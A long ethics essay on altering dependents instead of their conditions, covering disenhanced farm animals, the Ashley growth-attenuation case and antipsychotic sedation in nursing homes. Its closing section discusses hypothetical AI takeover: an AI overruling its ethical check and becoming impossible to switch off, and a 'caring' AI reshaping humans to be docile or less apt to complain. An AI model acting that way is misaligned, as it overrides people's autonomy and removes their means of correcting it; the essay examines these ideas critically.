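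Philosophers sometimes take the housing as given too. In most countries, farmers castrate male piglets without anesthesia to prevent an unpleasant taste in the meat and reduce fighting. In their paper on fertility drugs, Palmer and colleagues compare castration with a vaccine that suppresses the same hormones. If the pigs stay in intensive housing and must not develop the taste, the vaccine is clearly better for them, because it hurts much less and leaves their bodies whole. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that they are holding the housing constant and that this assumption needs questioning. If it goes unquestioned, almost any alteration can look kind compared with something worse.

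In Resource's interview *Animal dilemmas* (2020), the Dutch philosopher Bernice Bovenkerk asked whether we should adapt the animal to the barn or the barn to the animal.

### Hens that cannot see

Some chickens carry a mutation called rc, which destroys the light-sensing cells of the eye and leaves them blind from hatching. Ali compared blind and sighted hens for two months in *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (1983). The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, took 44 grams less feed per day from the trough and kept more of their feathers. Ali thought the blind hens might have commercial value. He and K. M. Cheng published similar findings in 1985, which philosophers later discussed.

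Ali did not test the blind hens at the densities of conventional battery cages, although people often describe them as hens that did well in crowded cages. Ali's tighter density gave each hen 1,000 square centimeters, a little more than one and a half sheets of letter paper, while the EU required only 550 before it banned conventional battery cages. At the densities Ali tested, crowding and flock size affected the blind hens' performance less than the sighted hens'.

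*The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) points out other limits. Ali and Cheng followed the birds only from 20 to 28 weeks of age, and the sighted hens they used for comparison pecked each other so badly that almost any hen that did not peck would have looked well off. Blind cocks also had trouble mating, so fertility was poor.

Later research on other blind strains was less encouraging. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones, and members of the same group then ran a follow-up. Sandøe and colleagues, who include several of these researchers, report that blind chicks struggled to find food and weighed less from two weeks of age. In the follow-up, nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of the sighted chicks. Blind birds walked in circles,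 pecked at the air and bumped into things. They also coordinated their behaviour less with the rest of the flock, which matters to such a social animal. Adult hens that had always been blind spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, while sighted hens spent 21.2%.

The follow-up compared blind birds with sighted birds of a separate line, so other inherited differences may explain part of the gap. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, avoids this problem by returning to the rc strain and comparing blind and sighted birds from the same matings. The blind birds weighed no less than the sighted ones. When an experimenter held them on their backs and let go, the blind birds generally got up sooner, which researchers take as a sign of less fear.

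That seems to support Ali, but the mutation may act directly on the brain and shorten this response without reducing fear. Also, by ten weeks, blind males still got up significantly sooner than sighted birds, but blind females, the birds an egg farmer would keep, no longer did.

Blind hens may also need changes to their housing, which the proposal to use them was meant to avoid. Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction* reports that researchers working with another blind strain had to replace the nipple drinkers with cups that the birds could find more easily. The birds also adapted better when they had sighted companions to follow.

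No commercial breeder had adopted blind hens when Sandøe and colleagues wrote about them. They thought blindness would probably make hens' lives worse overall, which is reasonable, though less certain for the rc strain than for the others. A better test would follow blind and sighted rc hens from hatching through a full laying life, in both ordinary and good housing.

### If only welfare matters

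Even if blind hens turn out to fare badly, losing some other capacity might improve farm animals' lives. Philosophers use "disenhancement" to mean removing a capacity from an animal so that its living conditions trouble it less. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson called it a conundrum. As *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* summarizes the problem, creating blind chickens or unfeeling cows would reduce suffering, yet most people think it would be wrong.

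*Should We Genetically “Disenhance” Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their “Welfare”?*, an article by the campaign group United Poultry Concerns, presents Thompson as arguing that breeding blind chickens would improve welfare if the birds minded crowding less. But he posed this as a puzzle and noted that there may be simpler remedies.

The British veterinarian John Webster used blind hens to argue against the view that only welfare matters. Sandøe and colleagues set out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

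1. If only welfare matters, any change that gives farm animals better lives is an improvement on current farming.
2. Breeding blind hens would give hens better lives.
3. Breeding blind hens would not be an improvement on current farming.
4. Therefore, welfare is not all that matters.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The second is probably false, given the later research, so people who care only about welfare can avoid the conclusion here, but only by luck. They still need an answer for cases where disenhancement does help.

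Sandøe and colleagues look for that answer in the third step. Something can be better than current practice without being right. They compare blind hens with enriched cages, which have perches, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe. Someone can think these cages are better than bare ones and still oppose them because they may hold back the development of a good free-range system. Someone who cares only about welfare can oppose blind hens for the same reason, provided that better options are likely and that blind hens would hinder their development.

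This is a good reply. A farmer whose pigs are docked and no longer have bleeding tails, for example, has less reason to buy straw. But the reply gives up any objection in principle. If nobody was ever going to improve the housing, and blindness did make hens' lives better, Sandøe and colleagues would accept blind hens. They think the burden of proof would then fall on those who would leave the animals to suffer more. That is fair if the housing cannot change, but the people most likely to say it can't are those who would have to pay for the change.

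The definition of welfare matters too. Suppose a hen enjoys looking for food, and breeders remove both the desire and the enjoyment. She loses something if welfare includes pleasure, but not if it depends only on whether her desires are satisfied, because she no longer wants to look for food. Sandøe and colleagues think this makes the desire-based view more permissive, and perhaps less plausible.

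### Livestock that would not mind pain

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, Shriver (2009) proposed removing part of the animals' capacity to suffer. He relies on a distinction between the sensory side of pain, which is where it is and whether it burns or aches, and the affective side, which is how much we mind it. Morphine can separate the two, as can damage to a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex. Patients say they still feel the pain but it bothers them less.

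Mice cannot report this, so scientists watch what they avoid. Most animals learn to stay away from a place where they have been in pain. Mice that lacked a protein called P311 reacted normally to heat and pressure but did not learn to avoid the place where researchers had given them a painful injection. In another experiment, mice without two enzymes reacted normally to brief pain but licked an injured paw much less over the following hours. Shriver suggested making similar changes in pigs and cattle. His argument runs roughly like this:

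1. We should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can.
2. Factory farming causes a great deal of it.
3. Animals that did not mind pain would suffer less.
4. Too few people will become vegetarian to end this suffering.
5. People would accept meat from such animals, and producing it would not burden them much.
6. Therefore, we should replace current livestock with such animals.

Shriver admits that several of these claims could be false, and that a change that works in mice may not work in pigs. Bruising could also be a problem, since an animal that does not mind pain may be more likely to get hurt. The livestock expert Temple Grandin has often pointed out that well-treated animals have fewer bruises and better meat.

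Handlers could also become rougher with the animals. Shriver worried about this because the animals could still feel fear and distress. Kazez (2009), in *Knock out meat continued*, thinks he should have worried more. Workers who believe an animal feels less pain will probably take less care with it, and some of what they do may still make it suffer.

The fourth step overlooks the possibility that people can keep eating pork and pay for straw. Shriver compares altered animals only with a world in which everyone gives up meat, which he rightly thinks is unlikely. His argument is stronger for suffering that better housing cannot prevent, such as that of an animal a slaughterhouse fails to kill immediately.

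Shriver also notes that the altered mice survived well in cages, which he thinks makes them a good model for sows and veal calves kept in pens too small for them to injure themselves. Livestock altered the same way would be in more danger outside those pens because pain is a warning, as Discover's *Are pain free animals the future of meat* points out. Farmers who adopted such animals would have a welfare reason to keep them confined, and moving altered pigs to a field later would be harder than moving ordinary ones.

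### A rule for changing an animal's nature

Webster objected to blind hens on the grounds of telos, the needs and activities that make up a kind of animal's nature. Bernard Rollin, whose work Webster drew on, disagreed. Rollin argued that we must not violate the interests that an animal's telos gives it, but that the telos itself is "not sacred." He saw no moral problem with changing it if that would make the animals happier and harm nobody else.

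Rollin also proposed a rule, the conservation of welfare, under which altered animals must fare no worse than their parents did. *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"* gives Thompson's version, which permits a change if it does not make pain, suffering or other losses of welfare more likely. The rule rules out breeding an even flatter-faced pug or a turkey too heavy for its legs, without needing a theory about what is natural.

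But the parents may have lived badly, so a hen slightly less miserable than her mother in the same poor cage satisfies the rule. The rule also allows the farmer to take the whole benefit of a change. Suppose blindness made hens less troubled by crowding, and a farmer added more hens until each was as badly off as before. He would have kept to the rule, because no hen would fare worse than her parents. If blind hens really do go on laying well in tighter quarters, he has a financial reason to do this. The rule is useful for deciding which changes to forbid, but a farmer who claims to be helping his animals should have to meet a higher standard.

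### The appeal to integrity

Some critics think welfare is the wrong thing to measure. Bovenkerk, Brom and Van Den Bergh (2002), in *Brave New Birds*, imagine "quasi-chickens," living lumps of chicken flesh that do nothing but lay eggs. If such a lump feels nothing, its welfare cannot be bad. Many people still think something has gone wrong, and animal ethicists use the idea of integrity to explain what. On this view, an animal should remain whole and able to live as its kind does, and people need a good reason to interfere with that. Breeding hens to be blind for the sake of cheaper eggs would therefore be wrong even if the hens were content.

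Bovenkerk later told Resource that the motive for a change affects whether people see it as an attack on an animal's integrity. Few object when a vet amputates a dog's tail because of a tumor, but many object when a farmer docks a pig's tail. This view gives weight to the keeper's reasons, which a simple count of pleasures and pains leaves out.

It also shows a weakness in the idea of integrity. If the same cut violates integrity in one case and not in the other, the difference depends partly on us. Bovenkerk accepts this, and thinks the debate is less about what animals experience than about how people want to live with them. Sandøe and colleagues ask those who appeal to integrity why a change should matter morally if it makes no difference to the animal or anyone else, and find that critics of blind hens have not really tried to answer.

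The appeal to integrity is most convincing for a docked pig, which had a whole tail and lost it. It is harder to apply to a hen born blind, unless we compare her with other chickens. It is weakest for the quasi-chicken. If no animal is there to feel anything, it is hard to see whose integrity the change violates, and the objection may be little more than disgust.

### Is a blind hen worse off than she would have been?

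Breeding a hen to be blind may neither harm nor help her, because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. People on both sides of the debate often assume it does one or the other.

The usual example involves a human child. Crisp quotes David Boonin's version in *Impersonality and Non-identity*. In it, Wilma plans to have a baby. If she conceives now, her child will have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she takes a harmless pill every day for two months before conceiving, her child will be healthy. She finds the pills a nuisance, so she conceives now.

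Most people think Wilma did something wrong, but it is hard to say whom she wronged. If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have met, producing a different child. The child she has could not have been born healthy, and its only alternative was never to exist. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, Wilma has not harmed her child.

The same reasoning applies to animals. In *Does breeding a bulldog harm it*, Palmer points out that breeding a dog with unavoidable health problems does not make that dog worse off, since a healthier puppy would have been a different dog. She has made the same point about blind hens. Sandøe and colleagues explain why this is a problem for defenders of animal rights. Blinding a sighted hen would violate her rights, but a hen bred to be blind did not exist before her conception, so she had no rights for the breeding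 to violate.

The argument undermines the farmer's excuse just as much. If breeding a hen to be blind does not harm her because she would not otherwise have existed, it does not benefit her either, so the farmer cannot say he did it for her own good.

One solution, as with the tame foxes, is to compare the lives a farmer could bring about. If sighted hens in a good barn would live better than blind hens in a bad one, the farmer has a reason to choose the good barn, even though the hens would be different birds. Most people probably judge Wilma the same way.

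Another approach is to look at the people involved. Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the character of people who would do this, in their arrogance or coldness. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (2018) adds that disenhancement damages a relationship between farmers and their animals that is worth preserving. Palmer doubts the argument from character, since a scientist could pursue the work out of compassion. That seems right, though a farmer who refused to pay for better conditions would have less claim to be acting out of compassion.

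The non-identity problem also applies only to some cases. A piglet already exists when a farmer docks it, so docking can harm it in the ordinary sense. Keeping a blind hen in a barn where she cannot find the water can harm her in the same way. When a scientist edits a fertilized egg, the same animal would presumably have developed without the edit, so we can ask whether the edit was good for it.

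### What farmers have adopted

Farmers have not adopted blind hens or livestock that do not mind pain. Breeders have instead selected hens that peck each other less. Together with better feed and housing, this has reduced pecking but not ended it.

Hornless cattle are much more common. Horns injure other cattle and the people who handle them, so farmers usually burn out a calf's horn buds with a hot iron, which is painful. Some cattle, such as Angus, naturally never grow horns, and breeders have long spread the trait by ordinary mating. Breeding out horns is slower in dairy cattle, because many of the best animals have them. An American company, Recombinetics, used gene editing to copy the hornless variant into dairy cattle. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found stray bacterial DNA in one of its bulls, and the edited cattle are still not commonly farmed.

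Hornlessness is easier to defend than blindness. A calf born without horns avoids the hot iron, the herd has fewer injuries, and a hornless cow can still do almost everything other cows do. But some farmers keep horned cows safely by giving them more room, and compared with that, hornlessness mainly saves the farmer space.

Gene editing has gone further with disease. In 2025 the FDA approved a pig edited to resist a virus that kills piglets and makes sows miscarry. Bovenkerk told Resource that making pigs virus-proof would save their lives, but that there would probably be fewer viruses if farmers did not crowd their pigs. She is probably right, though this virus infects well-kept herds too. A pig that cannot catch it has lost nothing it needs, so the edit is closer to a vaccine than to blinding a hen. But farmers who no longer fear the disease may crowd their pigs even more.

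## When the dependents are people: the Ashley treatment and sedation in nursing homes

Pig farmers dock tails partly because changing the barn costs more. People who care for severely disabled children, or for old people with dementia, also work within limits, such as how much one parent can lift or how many staff are on the night shift. Some have altered the dependent person rather than the conditions of care, and have said, often sincerely, that they did it for the person's own good.

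Doctors in Seattle kept one disabled girl small at her parents' request. On a much larger scale, nursing homes across the United States have quieted residents with antipsychotics, which doctors normally prescribe for illnesses such as schizophrenia.

### Keeping a child small

*Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (Gunther and Diekema, 2006) describes a six-year-old girl whose development had never passed that of an infant. Her parents later called her Ashley in public. Specialists could not find the cause of her brain impairment and did not expect it to improve. She could not sit up, walk or speak, and she was fed through a tube. She smiled and made sounds when people were affectionate with her. Her parents cared for her and her two healthy siblings at home.

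Ashley then began puberty early, and within six months she grew from the 50th to the 75th percentile for length. Her parents feared that she would become too big for them to manage and that strangers would have to take over her care.

The parents asked her doctors to keep her small, and together they settled on high doses of estrogen. Estrogen speeds up growth during puberty at ordinary levels, but very high levels slow growth and make the growth plates in the bones close early, after which the bones cannot lengthen. Doctors had used this effect since the 1950s to limit the height of tall teenage girls, usually by 2 to 10 centimeters, but most of those girls had nearly finished growing when treatment began. Gunther and Diekema predicted that treating an average five-year-old boy might make him as much as 60 centimeters shorter and more than 45 kilograms lighter as an adult.

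Surgeons first removed Ashley's uterus, because estrogen at these doses causes uterine bleeding, and controlling it would have required a second hormone that may raise the risk of blood clots. The operation also spared her periods and any future cancer of the uterus. She then received estrogen through the skin every day. After a little more than a year, she had almost stopped growing and had had no complications.

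The surgeons also removed her breast buds, the tissue from which breasts develop. Carlson and Dorfman (2007) point out in *Investigative Report Regarding the “Ashley Treatment”* that Gunther and Diekema's article omits this. They wrote the report for the Washington Protection and Advocacy System, the state's watchdog for disabled people, and learned of the removal from the hospital ethics committee's opinion, the surgeon and the parents' website.

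### Easier to lift, better cared for

Gunther and Diekema based their argument on the fact that a smaller person is easier to lift. Parents who can pick up their daughter without a hoist will probably move her more often and take her on more outings, which gives her more company and fewer medical problems. They can also keep her at home longer, when the only alternative might be an institution or foster care. Gunther and Diekema saw no conflict between the parents' interests and the child's. They did not think she would miss being tall, since she would never look for a job or a partner.

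The parents similarly wrote on their website that the treatment addressed Ashley's "discomfort and boredom," and they denied that they had wanted to make their own work easier.

This argument is better than most arguments for altering animals. A girl who cannot move herself benefits when her parents can carry her, whereas a cat gains little from an undamaged sofa. Because the girl's benefit depends on her parents', it is hard to tell which benefit drove the decision by imagining one without the other.

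It is more useful to ask what else could have helped. Saint Joseph's University's *Is the “Ashley Treatment” ethical?* quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who wanted more attention to home help and properly sized wheelchairs and bathtubs. Gunther and Diekema mention hoists mainly as an obstacle to physical contact between parent and child. They do not compare caring for a small child with caring for a full-sized one with a good hoist and a paid helper. Their warning about institutions resembles the surrender argument for pets, except that these parents dreaded giving up their daughter's care and were trying to avoid it.

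The lifting argument also covers only part of the treatment, since removing breast buds hardly makes a child lighter. The parents said the removal would spare Ashley discomfort and possible tumors. In an early version of their website, they added that large breasts could "sexualize" her to a caregiver and invite abuse, which is an argument for changing her body because of what someone else might do to it.

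The philosophers S. Matthew Liao, Julian Savulescu and Mark Sheehan examined best interests and convenience in *The Ashley Treatment* (2007). In a passage quoted by the Japanese blog gordias (2007), they write that if society believes the treatment violates Ashley's dignity, it must give her caregivers enough support that they do not have to resort to such measures.

This demand is fair, because it is hard to justify condemning the parents while refusing to pay for a helper. But it concerns what society owes the parents and doesn't settle whether the treatment was good for Ashley. If somebody has decided not to provide help, stunting her growth may be the best choice left to her parents, just as docking may be best for a pig in a bare pen.

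The 2011 paper *Disability* defends the treatment more directly. It judges a condition by its effect on a person's wellbeing in her circumstances, rather than by how far it departs from the human norm. On this view, making Ashley small could be an enhancement, given her brain impairment and if the claims about her wellbeing are true.

Those claims have had little testing, and twenty years after the first report, the argument that smaller children receive better care is still mostly a prediction. When Gunther and Diekema published that report, they had followed one child for about a year, and most of what they knew about side effects came from healthy teenagers. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), a professional body, opposes the treatment. AAIDD's board says in *Growth Attenuation*, a May 2026 statement, that it knows of no study that has tracked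 medical complications or the wellbeing of the children and their families.

### The disability-rights objection

Many disabled people saw the treatment as an attack on Ashley's dignity. Disability Rights Washington, the state watchdog, quotes Anne McDonald, who was the size of a four-year-old at 18. She wrote that people infantilized her because of her size, and "I don't recommend it."

Gunther and Diekema had considered this objection. They thought being treated like a small child was unlikely to harm someone whose mind would always be that of a small child, and might even suit her. If they were right about Ashley's mind, we can learn little about her experience from McDonald's. AAIDD replies that people can grossly underestimate what children with severe motor impairments understand. A child who cannot speak or point has few ways to show that her doctors are wrong, so a decision that depends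 on their judgment needs more checking than usual, especially if it cannot be undone.

Carlson and Dorfman also consider the treatment discriminatory, because nobody would have sought it for a child without a disability. That alone is weak evidence of discrimination, since many good treatments are only for disabled people. The objection is stronger against some of the parents' reasons. A surgeon would not normally remove a healthy six-year-old's breast buds to prevent cancer decades later, so preventing cancer could hardly have been enough of a reason without a judgment that Ashley had no use for breasts.

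*Navigating Growth Attenuation in Children with Profound Disabilities* (2010) describes how a group of twenty people tried to write guidance for doctors. They could not reach a consensus, but most accepted a compromise.

Nobody seems to know how many children have had the treatment since. AAIDD, citing a 2015 survey of pediatric endocrinologists, says use of the treatment has reportedly continued, but gives no number. Cases are hard to count, partly because a doctor can prescribe estrogen without involving a hospital.

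### The missing court order

The hospital's ethics committee agreed in 2004 that the likely benefits to Ashley outweighed the risks. It also told her parents that it had no authority to decide whether the hysterectomy was legal, and advised them to seek a "court review." Their lawyer wrote a letter saying they did not need a court order because sterilization was not the only purpose of the surgery. The surgeon believed this letter satisfied the committee's condition. He checked with the hospital's medical director and operated.

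The Washington Protection and Advocacy System concluded that the lawyer was wrong. The state's supreme court had ruled in *In re Hayes* that parents cannot consent to the sterilization of a child with a developmental disability. A court has to decide, after a hearing in which someone with no stake in the outcome represents the child. Whoever wants the surgery must prove nine conditions by clear and convincing evidence, including that the child is likely to have sex soon in circumstances that could lead to pregnancy and that less drastic contraception is unworkable. The *Hayes* court thought that even a 16-year-old was too young for many of these conditions to be proved.

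The test fits Ashley's case awkwardly, because her parents had several reasons for the hysterectomy besides preventing pregnancy. But a hearing would have given her an advocate who could question the doctors' predictions and ask about hoists.

Appointing an advocate is not enough to protect a dependent person. In a later Washington case, the parents of K.M., a girl with the same diagnosis as Ashley, asked a court to approve her sterilization. The guardian appointed to represent K.M. agreed with her parents and did not cross-examine any of their witnesses, and the trial court approved the surgery. An appeals court called the appointment a "meaningless gesture" and ruled that K.M. needed someone who would argue for her.

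American courts once approved many sterilizations of people in institutions. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had placed in an institution for "feebleminded" people. The court accepted that the operation would serve her welfare as well as society's. It also reasoned that institutions could release sterilized people they would otherwise have to confine, much as owners say a neutered dog can have more freedom. Historians later found that Buck's lawyer had close ties to the institution and called no witnesses for her. States sterilized more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's. Gunther and Diekema acknowledge this history and note that many victims could have lived independently, married and raised children. They argue that their own patients are different because those patients depend on others for everything.

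Doctors in Mexico still perform hysterectomies without a medical need on young women with intellectual disabilities, and rarely submit their reasons to an ethics committee, according to *Clinical, Epidemiologic and Ethical Aspects of Hysterectomy in Young Females* (Márquez-González, Valdez-Martínez and Bedolla, 2021). Parents interviewed for *Qualitative Focus Groups with Professionals of Special Education and Parents* said that doctors had presented the operation as the only option because their daughters were vulnerable to sexual abuse and could become pregnant. Ashley's parents also listed protection against pregnancy as a benefit. But a hysterectomy does not stop sexual abuse, and it rules out pregnancy, one of the signs that might alert other people to it.

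### Drugs for "discipline or convenience"

Federal rules give nursing home residents the right to be free from restraints used for "discipline or convenience" and not needed to treat medical symptoms. The right covers physical restraints, such as straps, and chemical restraints, which are drugs used in the same way. Guidance for inspectors defines convenience as altering a resident's behavior in a way that reduces the staff's work and is not in the resident's best interest.

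The definition depends on a drug's effect, so an inspector does not have to prove a nurse's intent. But staff who need a quiet ward can sincerely believe that a restless resident is better off sedated, and the part about best interests lets them use that belief as a defense. A sedated resident who looks calm may still be distressed, as may a frightened pet that has been drugged.

Dementia can make people agitated, aggressive or prone to wandering. Antipsychotics may calm them, but they can also cause sedation, falls and strokes. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that the drugs are associated with nearly twice the risk of death in older people with dementia. It estimates that American nursing homes gave them to more than 179,000 people every week without an appropriate diagnosis.

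That estimate doesn't measure how many people were drugged for convenience. Some of the people it includes were probably in severe distress that nothing else had relieved, and a resident with the right diagnosis may still get the drug because the home is short of staff.

Human Rights Watch's full report, *They Want Docile*, gives an example of this pressure. Laurel Cline visited her 88-year-old mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, twice a day because she feared the home had too few staff to feed and change her. "Every little thing, they want to put you on psych meds," she said. She eventually persuaded the home to stop the antipsychotics.

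### Fewer drugs, or more diagnoses?

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, began a campaign against unnecessary antipsychotics in 2012. It published each home's rate of use and, from 2015, counted that rate toward the home's star rating. CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* reports that the share of long-stay residents on the drugs fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Treatment also became slightly shorter. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* followed residents with dementia for six months after they started a drug and found that the average time on it fell from about 126 days to about 121.

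However, the official rate leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, because antipsychotics may be appropriate for them. A home could therefore improve its rate either by giving the drugs to fewer residents or by recording more of them as having schizophrenia. The illness usually begins in early adulthood, so a first diagnosis at 85 should raise questions.

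In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported a steep rise since 2015 in the number of residents whom nursing homes listed as having schizophrenia but whose Medicare records showed no such diagnosis. A 2023 paper states a similar finding in its title, *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*.

It is less certain that the ratings caused this. Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* summarizes a study by Theresa Shireman that compared new exempting diagnoses among residents with dementia before and after the 2012 and 2015 policies and found no increase linked to either. This is evidence that the policies did not set off a wave of false diagnoses, though false diagnoses may already have been widespread before the policies.

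CMS has since changed how it counts. The old measure relied on the homes' own assessments, which covered drugs given in a seven-day window. The new one also uses insurance claims to find drugs the assessments missed and to check the exempting diagnoses. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) puts the national rate at 14.64% under the old measure and 16.98% under the new one, or about one long-stay resident in six. CMS does not say how much of the difference comes from false diagnoses and how much from missed drugs. Comparing the new rate with the 23.9% of 2011 would be misleading, because the old measure probably missed some residents then too. Use has very likely fallen since 2011, but the exact size of the drop is unknown.

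The new measure appeared on the public website in January 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration weighs looser policies on nursing home antipsychotic use* relays a March *Washington Post* report that the government was reviewing its policy after lobbying by groups backed by the drugs' manufacturers. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, reports a reasonable criticism of the measure from a 2025 white paper. The rate does not separate appropriate prescriptions from inappropriate ones, so it could discourage a doctor from treating someone who needs the drug. That is a reason to examine individual prescriptions more closely, but dropping the measure would make it harder for families to spot homes that sedate many of their residents.

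### Outsiders with the power to ask

Cats have no legal representative when their owners decide to have them declawed. California bans declawing for convenience, but its ban covers only a few procedures on one species. Disabled people have much broader legal protection, and every American state has an agency like the one that investigated Ashley's case. These agencies can demand medical records, personnel files and handwritten notes if they have reason to suspect abuse or neglect. More than 60% of the members of the Washington agency's board and advisory councils have disabilities or are related to someone who does.

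As a result of the investigation, the hospital agreed not to sterilize a disabled person or limit their growth without a court order, to tell the watchdog about such requests, and to put a disability-rights advocate on its ethics committee. But the watchdog began investigating only in January 2007, after Ashley's surgery, and after her doctors had published their article and her parents had started their website. Without the article and the website, the watchdog might never have heard of her.

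Outside checks on nursing homes are also uneven. They seem to have worked well for physical restraints. According to Skilled Nursing News' *'Little Opportunity to Prepare'* (2026), homes now use restraints so rarely that CMS removed the measure of their use from its star ratings in 2019 and will retire it altogether in January 2027. Sedation is harder to see than physical restraints, and inspectors have less time to look for it. CMS acknowledges that the federal inspection budget has been flat since 2015 while complaint investigations have risen more than 20%, and that some inspections behind its ratings were more than 45 months old.

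A new proposal could weaken another check. Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026) reports that CMS wants to let residents opt out of having discharge notices sent to the state ombudsman, whose office takes up residents' complaints. Some residents will have good reasons to want privacy, but one with dementia may sign whatever form the staff give her. If the home then wants her to leave because she is difficult to look after, the ombudsman may not find out.

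## The argument that a caring AI would reshape people

Residents of a nursing home depend on other people, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested in 1970 that humanity might come to depend on computers. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The article is not a careful record (it calls the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald"), so Minsky's exact words are uncertain.

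The scientists Darrach met expected governments and companies to hand more and more decisions to computers to save time and money, until machines were running the economy and much of national defense. Minsky thought people could program such a computer to check its decisions for their value to people. But a computer that wrote its own programs could also, without any malice, write one that overruled the check. The danger would come if it "rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation," as Darrach writes. By then people could not safely switch it off, because they would depend on it for too much.

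Minsky was talking about whether people would survive, and he did not suggest that computers would change them. Some people have welcomed the prospect of being looked after. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet." But people usually alter their pets, for example by neutering them, and anyone who takes the comparison seriously has to consider this as well as the care that pets receive.

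### The argument in steps

The argument that a caring AI would reshape people runs roughly like this:

1. An AI controls the conditions people live in, such as their food, housing, medicine and work.
2. Its task is to look after their welfare.
3. Some human traits make that task costly.
4. Changing those traits costs less than accommodating them.
5. Neither the AI's own goals nor anyone outside it gives it a strong enough reason to leave the traits alone.
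6. Therefore, the AI will change them, and it can describe the result as good care.

The conclusion does not follow without the fifth step, which is easy to leave out. Suppose that accommodating one person's restlessness takes 100 units of some resource a year, and removing it takes 2,000 units once. Over ten years, accommodation uses less, at 1,000 units. Over fifty years it uses 5,000, so an AI that plans that far ahead would save 3,000 units by removing the restlessness. If children inherited the change, the saving would grow with each generation.

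This calculation leaves out what the restlessness is worth to the person who has it. If the AI counted its loss as 60 units a year, the total over fifty years would be 3,000 units, which would cancel the whole saving. So the argument depends more on whether the AI places any value on the restlessness than on the resources the alteration requires.

The human examples in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

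| Human trait | Accommodating it | Altering it | Animal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | Room to travel, take risks and do demanding work | A drug or gene edit that makes people placid | Fluoxetine for a bored dog |
| Conflict | Courts, and enough space to live apart | A weaker capacity for anger | Beak trimming in hens |
| The wish for children | More homes, food and energy | Infertility, or no wish for children | Neutering |
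| Complaint | Finding out what is wrong and fixing it | A weaker urge to object | Debarking |

Some of these changes are defensible. Many people would welcome a world with less rage, although anger also moves people to resist injustice. Weakening the urge to complain is the most worrying change, because a caretaker learns about its other mistakes through complaints.

### Breeding, editing or just making people comfortable

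*Are we the Wolves now?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the history of dogs to people. It suggests that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might breed people to be more docile and predictable, to feel less stress and aggression, or to be smaller so that they use fewer resources. The AI could begin by nudging people toward certain partners, or with genetic modifications that it presents as protection against disease.

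The post lists possible motives without showing that an AI would have any of them, and some are hard to believe. One example is breeding human castes specialized in mathematics or pattern recognition, but an AI able to manage human reproduction would have little need for people to do that work. The motives that fit a caretaker are keeping people calmer or reducing the resources needed to look after them.

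Breeding would also be slow. After ten generations of very strict selection, most of the Novosibirsk foxes were still not in the tamest class. Ten human generations, at 25 years each, would take 250 years. According to the post, a superintelligence would probably avoid this delay by editing genes directly. Drugs and persuasion would be even faster because they work on people who are already alive.

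The change might not need force either. A Gresham College lecture describes domestication as arriving with "comfort, care, and convenience." The lecturer gives the example of his own two dogs, who get good food, healthcare and affection from another intelligence that designs and monitors their surroundings. The example shows why people might accept such an arrangement, but it makes the history of dogs sound gentler than it was. Dogs did not choose to trade freedom for security, and the ones that bit people often did not live to breed.

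### Would an AI want to keep people at all?

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the second step. They expect a superintelligence to have no interest in human welfare, and mostly expect it to kill everyone. They summarize two of their reasons in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

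*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* considers a more hopeful possibility, that an AI might keep us because it values interesting minds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could probably use the same matter and energy to build minds it found far more interesting. If it valued people as relics of its own history, it might store their brains or keep a digital record of them, which would not require anyone to stay alive. If it did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, they think the outcome would probably be horrible.

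People who loved the bulldog's face bred dogs to exaggerate it, and the dogs' breathing suffered. An AI that valued one thing about people, such as their smiles or their devotion, might likewise produce people with a great deal of it and little else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a caring AI is very unlikely, but their view also suggests how a partly caring one could go wrong.

Their pessimism rests largely on how small a share of possible goals includes everything people need to flourish. That reason is weaker than it looks, because developers do not pick goals at random. They train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which could bring the systems' goals much closer to human ones than chance would. But those goals may still not be close enough. The argument describes an AI that cares about people's comfort but not their independence, and its goals would be remarkably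 close to human ones compared with randomly chosen ones.

### People as the breeders

*Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an article published by Human Progress, argues that people are domesticating AI rather than the reverse. It defines domestication as control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates, while AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. Companies decide which models to develop and release, and customers and regulators influence those decisions.

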